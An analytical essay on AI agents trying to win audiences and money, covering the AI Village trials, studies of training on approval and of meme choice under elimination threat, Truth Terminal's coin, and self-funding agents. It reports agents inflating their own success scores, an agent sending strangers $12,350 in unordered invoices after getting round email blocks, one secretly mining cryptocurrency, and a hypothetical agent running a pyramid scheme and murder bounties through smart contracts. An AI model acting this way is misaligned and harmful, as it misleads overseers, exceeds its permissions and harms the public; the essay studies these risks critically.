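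Claude Opus 4.5 ran a newsletter on Substack, and a subscriber shared one of its posts within four hours. Its most rewarding exchanges came later, after it volunteered that it was an AI. One correspondent, Muninn Alder, wrote that this disclosure was the reason for replying: "It cost you something to include and it bought you everything." This is one person's reaction, but it suggests that disclosing that a writer is an AI doesn't necessarily put readers off.

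The same models did far better at work that did not depend on an audience. Claude Opus 5 began with a daily word game and found that its system for tracking where players came from had never worked. After moving to mathematics, it disproved about 480 conjectures. An agent can check a counterexample in graph theory with a program and try again immediately if it is wrong, while an agent writing a newsletter has to wait for strangers to take an interest. AI Digest's limits on outreach made it harder to attract that interest, and staff turned down several requests to email researchers or post on forums.

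The agents' reports of success were unreliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its outreach a score of 98.2 and reported seven comments on the software site GitHub. Another agent found that none had appeared, because a tool had failed without an error message. DeepSeek's score then fell to about 30.

Several other goals tested whether agents could get people to read, watch or turn up. The 2025 results come from AI Digest and the YouTube figures from AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026)

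| Goal | Date | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person | May–June 2025 | About 25 people came | Agents relied on a list of 93 email addresses that did not exist |
| Run an experiment on human volunteers | September 2025 | 39 of the 126 responses needed | Agents forgot to include the conditions they wanted to compare |
| Create a popular daily puzzle | November 2025 | Some early interest after 11 days and more than 120 marketing emails | Agents spent most of the time on technical faults |
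| Run a YouTube channel | May 2026 | 76 views for a video that the summary singles out | Several agents uploaded ten poor videos on the first day |

Newer models have since overtaken every model in the 2025 trials, as well as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents given individual goals in late 2026 included much stronger models, such as Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but few of those agents had to win an audience. The Village therefore provides good evidence that agents have become better at operating software, but little evidence that they attract more people or money.

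### Training a model on audience approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether an audience's approval causes models to make false claims. They compared two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after it had learned from that approval.

In the social media part of the experiment, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different biographies, each of whom commented on the posts and chose one. El and Zou kept the post that most readers preferred and discarded the other. After doing this for 1,024 articles, they fine-tuned the model on the winning posts by minimising the average of

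−log π(m | a)

Here a is the article, m is the winning post together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes m after reading a. Training therefore made the model more likely to write posts like the winners. In a second version, El and Zou also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The model's instructions were to stay truthful throughout.

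The trained and untrained models then competed on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked their posts for false content. In their summary, El and Zou report a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means simulated readers chose the trained Qwen's post 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts with false content rose from 1.66% (about 17 posts) for the untrained model to 4.79% (about 49) for the trained one.

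El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income. The last column gives the relative change in false content for that audience.

| Model | What it learned from | Chosen over the untrained model | False content before and after | Change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% to 3.97% | −12% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | +77% |
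| Llama | Winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% to 6.64% | −25% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −3% |

Training on approval made every version more popular, but false content rose in only three of the eight cases. El and Zou's conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong for their social media results. Populist language in election posts rose more consistently, increasing for both models and both audiences.

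Qwen's increase is larger than selection alone can explain. If 1.66% of posts contain something false, 3.3% of pairs contain at least one such post (1 − 0.9834²), so false posts can make up at most 3.3% of the winners. The two trained versions of Qwen reached 3.97% and 4.79%. Qwen may have learned a more general habit that makes errors more likely, such as including more detail. Specific figures may appeal to readers, but they also give a model more chances to be wrong. In El and Zou's example, the untrained model wrote about a bombing without giving a death toll. One trained version correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and the other wrote 80.

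Fine-tuning might also have made Qwen less accurate regardless of which posts El and Zou chose. Training a third model on randomly chosen posts would separate this effect from that of the readers' preferences.

### When the operator does the selecting

An operator who keeps the posts that do well creates similar pressure without changing the model, because those posts go back into its prompt, as Truth Terminal's did. Suppose that 2% of drafts contain an invented detail, and that such a draft has a 60% chance of being more popular than a draft without one. If the operator always keeps the more popular of two drafts, 2.4% of the kept drafts contain an invented detail. If each new set of drafts resembles the last ones kept, the share reaches 4.9% after four more rounds. The operator may see that some posts did better without ever noticing the invented details.

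This kind of drift is easier to undo than fine-tuning. The operator can delete the old posts from the prompt, and the model will write as it did before. A fine-tuned model keeps its new behavior even with an empty prompt, and removing it requires more training or restoring the earlier version.

### Choosing memes under threat of elimination

A change in the instructions can also be enough. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in a simulated social network and scored them in karma, a running total of votes like Reddit's. In each round, a model read a news story and a discussion about a real viral event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Some of the memes were funny or informative, and others were harmful, such as an edited photo of Boris Johnson with a noose.

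In the normal condition, the models tried to earn karma. In the threat condition, the prompt set a higher target, threatened to remove the agent if it missed the target, and claimed that it had been losing for several rounds. On average, the models chose a harmful meme 43% of the time in the normal condition and 58% under threat. The researchers also counted how often a model used words such as "offensive" or "risky" in its written assessment before choosing a harmful meme.

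| Model | Harmful choices, normal | Harmful choices, under threat | Concern stated, normal | Concern stated, under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 38% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 57% | 80% | 73% |
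| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% | 27% | 19% |

All ten models chose more harmful memes under threat than in the normal condition, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain. Sakib and colleagues report using 98 events, but GPT-5.1's rates of harmful choices, 39.13% and 60.87%, cannot come from 98 choices. They match 9 and 14 choices out of 23. If the model made only 23 choices in each condition, it stated a concern for all 9 harmful memes in the normal condition and for 6 of the 14 under threat, and the whole difference comes from a handful of decisions.

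It is also hard to tell how often the models knowingly chose something harmful. When the researchers showed models 92 of the memes outside the game, the models called 81 of them harmful. During the game, under threat, they had stated a concern about only 49, which suggests that they could often recognise a problem without mentioning it. But when the researchers sorted 380 of the "harmful" choices by hand, they judged only 152 to be genuinely harmful and the other 228 to be edgy.

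A follow-up with three of the models tested the parts of the threatening prompt separately. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Telling a model to pursue karma aggressively did not increase it, and neither did threatening language alone. A falling balance may have a similar effect on agents like those on iLands, although their prompts and tasks were very different.

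The models may not have chosen harmful memes in order to survive. When the same three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9 percentage points more often than they had chosen them as players. Their responses also included concerns more often. If self-preservation explained the harmful choices, removing the models' own stake should have made those choices less common. Perhaps the elimination rule instead made the karma target seem more important than the other instructions.

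Posting harmful memes was a poor strategy in any case. With b as a meme's base score, a post in the right community earned 6b karma, but a harmful one had a 30% chance of being removed and losing 4b instead. Its expected score was 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b, half that of a harmless meme with the same base score. The models had apparently learned from human writing that shocking posts do well, and they acted on this from the first round, before the simulated audience had rewarded anything.

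Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment does not work, because agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. The comparison is misleading, since agents that post more harmful memes also have more posts removed. For example, two agents that ignore removals might choose harmful memes 90% and 20% of the time. If moderators removed 30% of harmful posts, 77% of the agents' combined choices after a removal would be harmful, compared with 51% after a round without one. A fair test would compare each agent's choices after moderators removed a harmful post with its choices after they left one up.

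### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou checked one result by showing people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. El and Zou did not run a similar check on the social media posts. Real readers might have reacted differently to those, because they can look up a death toll or unfollow an account that keeps getting things wrong.

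Simulated people can also share a weakness that real people would not. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, told ten agents to cheat 100 simulated users out of money. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41 of the users, while those running on the smallest Llama model cheated 2. Agents running on more capable models generally did better, but a single model, Qwen-2.5-32B, played all 100 users, so a trick that worked on one was likely to work on many others.

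The Village had a real audience, but the sums were tiny. Opus 4 earned about $5 per order in the merchandise contest. At that rate, a dozen more orders from one viewer would have nearly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's profit and moved it narrowly into first place. None of these trials included a token, so they can't show what happens when speculators join an audience.

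## What the cases imply about AI gaining money and influence

In October 2024 an X account called AISafetyMemes posted that Marc Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had since "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Ettinger traces much of Truth Terminal's sudden fame to this post. Some readers thought they were watching an early version of a disaster that AI researchers had warned about.

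*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that money helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals may all seek it. An AI that cannot open a bank account might still get money by persuading people to give it some. According to Lazar, Ayrey called the Truth Terminal episode "a shot across the bow" from a future in which AI agents take part in the human economy.

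### Did the model talk people into paying?

Andreessen's grant is the best evidence for the warning. He had no coin to promote, and he paid after the model had given him an amount and a purpose for the money. In Walker's BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Ayrey says Andreessen first contacted him privately to check that the bot was truly autonomous. Andreessen did not answer the BBC's questions. If Ayrey is right, the AI's apparent independence helped bring in the money, although Ayrey told his followers within days that it did not post unsupervised.

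Rich people often give money to strange art projects, and Andreessen knew that a person was running this one. He has described the payment as an unconditional grant. Nothing suggests that the model deceived him or that he regretted the payment.

Sceptics replied to the viral post on the day it spread. Ettinger quotes one who pointed out that the wallet contained gifts, not trading profits, and that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone". A stranger had made the coin, and the $150 million was the paper value of everybody's tokens. On this view, the story shows that cryptocurrency traders will put money into almost any joke, but it is weak evidence about AI.

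The sceptics were right that people gave Truth Terminal things, but those gifts were still resources. The warning was about an AI that people give things to, so the sceptics' point does little to answer it. Some of the wealth also became cash. Ayrey's side sold 15 million Fartcoin in January 2025, two days after the price had peaked at about $2.50. Even at 7 cents each, the coins would have brought in $1 million, so the sale almost certainly raised more.

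Traders also cared whether an AI was involved. The price of GOAT fell sharply when they suspected that a person was writing the posts, which would not have mattered to them if any joke had been enough. But they only needed to believe that an AI was writing, so a much weaker model could have made just as much money.

Neither side gave much attention to persistence. An AI that seeks money in the way the warning describes should try something else when its first approach fails. Truth Terminal's story shows little sign of this, but Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), which describes a trial from August 2026, shows plenty. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

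One of them, Qwen 3.8, sold audits of software projects. When it reached the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to a second email service, which temporarily blocked it after 113 messages. Because the payment company Stripe emails invoices itself, Qwen then used it to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was a legitimate sales technique. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

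The seven agents earned nothing from customers. Qwen pursued money persistently but got none. Truth Terminal, which wrote jokes, received millions. The danger in the warning requires a single system that both pursues money persistently and gets it, and none of these systems did both.

Marino and Juels mention an example that needed no persuasion and attracted no followers. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning it by doing computation for a blockchain. This is closer to the old argument about AI risk than anything Truth Terminal did.

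### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, who later became head of Microsoft AI, had already proposed a test of whether an AI can make money. Alan Turing's test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, would instead have an AI try to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months by trading on an online retail platform.

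To pass the test, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run advertising. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Ettinger reports that some people thought Truth Terminal was passing when its wallet approached $1 million.

| | What happened | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Andreessen sent bitcoin, and strangers sent GOAT, Fartcoin and hundreds of other tokens | No. The AI has to make the money from an investment |
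| Price rises | Traders bought the coins, partly because of the posts | Partly. Marketing is on Suleyman's list, but an unsold token is not income |
| Sales | Ayrey and a committee sold most of the Fartcoin to a private buyer | The money was real, but people negotiated the deal |
| Decisions | The model posted a wallet address and endorsed GOAT, both after prompting from people | No. The AI has to plan the business and do the work |

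Ayrey's involvement does not by itself disqualify Truth Terminal, because Suleyman allows a human to approve steps and handle the bank account. Ayrey also has some evidence that the endorsement was the model's own. He told Walker that he sampled its answer repeatedly and that "basically" every sample endorsed the coin. His account is easy to believe because the model's earlier output included a promise to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus.

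Truth Terminal failed because there was no business. It bought no stock and had no customers, and Andreessen's money did not buy the tokens that made it rich. Even if a more generous judge treated it as an entertainer whose fans paid in tokens, nearly all of its later fortune came from one coin out of hundreds, and the model had not chosen to receive that coin.

Even an AI that followed the rules could pass the test by luck. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a newer version of Suleyman's test, which adds the word "legally" and does not mention a retail platform. An agent could pass that version with a single bet. Suppose that 1,000 agents each stake $100,000 on a gamble that has a 10% chance of paying ten times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. About 100 would end up with $1 million, but the 1,000 agents together would roughly break even.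 A single success would therefore prove little unless the organisers also published the failures.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* does publish them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Three of the strongest public models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The models could create other agents to help, but people could not step in. The rules banned unsolicited messages and any product that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

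| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. A same-day printing service for funeral programmes lost the most, $503, and made two sales.

This result is weak evidence against Suleyman's July 2023 forecast that an AI might pass his test in as little as two years, because 77 hours is a very short time. A business growing steadily enough to multiply its money by ten in 90 days would be only about $85 ahead after 77 hours, and most new shops spend money on advertising before they earn any. The same trial over three months would be much more informative.

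### Effects that nobody planned

Lazar agrees with the sceptics that the AI was not acting alone. He calls Ayrey the agent's agent, since Ayrey consulted the model and then acted for it. He still thinks the episode was important. GOAT took off after exchanges between Truth Terminal, another AI account and swarms of bots that promote new coins, and nobody had set these up to work together.

Suppose one program reposts whatever people are talking about, a second launches coins based on popular posts, and a third buys coins that people are mentioning more often. When a joke becomes popular, the second program launches a coin based on it. As people mention the coin more, the third program buys it, which raises the price. People then talk about the price, and the first program reposts what they say. Each program does a simple job, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the loop, and switching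 off the model that wrote the joke would not stop it.

Lazar compares this to flash crashes, in which automated traders react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. He expects future agents to find weaknesses in markets much as security testers find them in software, but whoever runs the agents can keep the profits.

GOAT's rise was only partly unplanned, since the people who made, bought and promoted the coin all wanted its price to rise. Human speculators also created bubbles long before bots existed. Lazar does not estimate how much of the buying was automated. Someone could do so by sorting the wallets that traded GOAT in its first week into human and automated ones. If bots did only a small part of the buying, his comparison with flash crashes would be much weaker.

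Lazar opposes a general ban on such agents, partly because it would be hard to enforce, and suggests that small shocks like this one could prepare society for larger ones. This one cost people who bought GOAT near its peak about 99% of their money if they held on. Society could have learned more from it if the people behind the project had published more of their methods, which Lazar also urges them to do.

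### A fiction that people acted on

Murray Shanahan and Beth Singler are more interested in the story Truth Terminal told. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, they call the coin a "vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". Hyperstitions are self-fulfilling fictions, which the philosopher Nick Land contrasts with superstitions, which are merely false beliefs.

Once a reader had turned the model's prophecy about Goatseus Maximus into a coin, the coin's success made the prophecy look impressive, which attracted more buyers. Even a trader who thought the prophecy was nonsense could buy the coin if he expected to resell it at a higher price.

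This account explains how text alone can have large effects, even if the model that wrote it has no plan. But it is much easier to use it to explain an outcome than to predict one. Walker found that Truth Terminal's website also listed planting "a LOT of trees" and buying Marc Andreessen among its goals, and that the bot has claimed to be a forest and a god. The Andreessen goal has not been met. Making the Goatseus Maximus prophecy come true took one reader about a minute and less than $2, and gave that reader a chance of getting rich. Readers are much less likely to act on a fiction when doing so is expensive and earns them nothing.

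Shanahan and Singler also describe a slower version of the loop. Language models learn how an AI character behaves partly from stories about AI, so some people hope that publishing kinder stories will improve how models behave. Less pleasant material could also shape models this way. For example, Zerebro's founder says it learned partly from the Infinite Backrooms.

### Whose money is it?

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, expects cybercriminals to be the first to force AI agents on the public. He told Walker that Truth Terminal shows how such tools will soon be used "to convince people to send their owners money." He was not accusing Ayrey of a crime.

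Munger's prediction doesn't depend on an AI having its own goals, and the other cases fit it well. Vedal receives the money viewers spend on Neuro-sama, and buyers accuse Zerebro's founders of taking millions. If anyone had paid Qwen's invoices, the money would have gone to an account Bottleneck Labs had opened.

People already persuade one another to send money, and AI may not have made this cheap yet. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails and ran up about $2,800 in model fees. That is about a dollar per email, although the fees also covered other work, and a criminal could use a cheaper model. The emails were not very convincing either. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed them, and one recipient started a thread to ask who else was getting the spam.

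Munger's view also leaves out that Qwen's operators had not asked for false invoices and stopped them when they found out. An owner may profit from conduct that they never ordered.

### Why human helpers may not make an agent safer

Truth Terminal's reliance on human help, the usual reason people give for dismissing its story, is reassuring only if a more dangerous agent would be unable to find people to help it.

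According to Marino and Juels, tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Truth Terminal could not have created a wallet by writing text, so it would have failed that part. It still got one after an X user prompted it, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Other people made the coin, sent the tokens and spread the news. An agent with willing helpers can do without many of the abilities that such tests measure.

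A large audience makes helpers easier to find. If one follower in 100,000 would do the account a serious favour, an account with 250,000 followers can expect two or three volunteers, while one with 40 will almost certainly have none. Helpers need not be gullible, since some people helped Truth Terminal because it was funny and others because they hoped to make money. Despite its failures, Qwen got a developer to recommend its service on X in exchange for a free audit.

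But helpers can also refuse. Job seekers told Grok to stop, email companies blocked Qwen, and Bottleneck Labs shut both agents down. Ayrey filtered posts and kept the key to the wallet throughout GOAT's rise. An agent that depends on people needs their continued cooperation, and they may stop helping if it asks for something more harmful than a joke coin.

This protection depends on whether somebody else can take the helper's place. One person who controls an essential step is therefore a much better safeguard than many people who control steps anyone could perform. If the person who created GOAT had refused, any other reader could have made the coin, but nobody else could have sent a payment that Ayrey refused to send.

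That person must also be willing to say no. Ayrey told Walker that letting the bot act entirely alone would be "irresponsible". He steers it away from truly horrible posts, such as any that might start a riot, by asking the model for more answers and choosing the one closest to what it seems to mean. "I can't cheat," he said. "I have to let it tweet." He also asks the model what it wants and tries to make it happen, and he compared it to a badly behaved dog that was, in a sense, walking him. He could veto anything but chose to do so rarely, and he owned GOAT himself.

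### When nobody can reverse the payment

Marino and Juels are concerned with agents that no longer need a person like Ayrey. An agent with its own wallet can also use smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold tokens and pay them out when certain conditions are met. Once a smart contract is running, even its creator usually cannot change it.

| What an agent does | With a bank account | With a blockchain |
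|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong person | The bank can often reverse the payment | Only the recipient can send it back |
| Runs a fraud | The bank or a court can freeze the account | The contract can go on taking victims' money |
| Hides who it is | The bank must identify its customers | The address does not show an owner's name |
| Hires a stranger | The stranger has to trust it to pay | The contract holds the fee and pays it automatically |

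In the paper's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings by any means, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent does not stop the scheme from attracting victims. The agent then bets on the deaths of politicians and offers a reward for killing them. A smart contract guarantees payment, so a killer would not have to trust the agent or even know that it was an AI.

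The reward is the least certain part, because a contract can check whether tokens have moved on its own blockchain but not whether somebody has died. Confirming a death requires an outside source of information, called an oracle, and the people who run it could refuse to supply the answer. The pyramid scheme avoids this problem because all the information it needs is on the blockchain.

Marino and Juels acknowledge other limits. Criminals usually want to convert their tokens to ordinary money, and the exchanges that do this can identify and block customers. The Automaton and the x402 payment system both use stablecoins, which the companies behind them can freeze. An agent that pays for its servers with stablecoins is therefore easier to stop than one that uses bitcoin. The owners of the computers an agent runs on can also unplug them.

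Blockchain payments are hard to undo, but the people who receive them are often not fully anonymous. Nobody could reverse Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift, and the recipient kept it. The person who robbed Grok's wallet returned most of the money, reportedly after members of the coin's community had found out who he was.

Marino and Juels argue that AI agents add new risks to old cryptocurrency crimes because they make more mistakes than careful criminals do, may pursue goals nobody gave them, and can run in large numbers. Many of their proposed protections rely on a person whom the agent cannot replace. For example, large payments could require a human signature, or a contract could include an off switch. They warn that agents might learn to get approval from people who barely check what they sign.

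### How much a self-funding agent would need

They also see money as a step towards self-replication, in which an AI runs copies of itself on computers it pays for. The Bottleneck Labs trial offers a rough guide to the cost. Its seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or $133 each per day, though most were asleep much of the time. At that rate, one agent costs about $49,000 a year and a hundred cost $4.9 million. Andreessen's grant would have run one agent for just over a year.

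Some agents are much cheaper to run, but they do correspondingly little. Those on iLands use about 23 cents' worth of computing a day, so one generous reader could support several for a year.

Truth Terminal's sale of Fartcoin could have paid for at least twenty of the expensive agents for a year. But its income would not have grown with the number of copies, because they would have shared the same fans and the same joke, and posts from a hundred copies would have been spam. An AI that funds its own copies needs work that each new copy can sell. Researchers could trace only $187,861 from ten months of x402 payments on the Base blockchain to services they could name, enough to run four or five of the Bottleneck Labs agents for those ten months.
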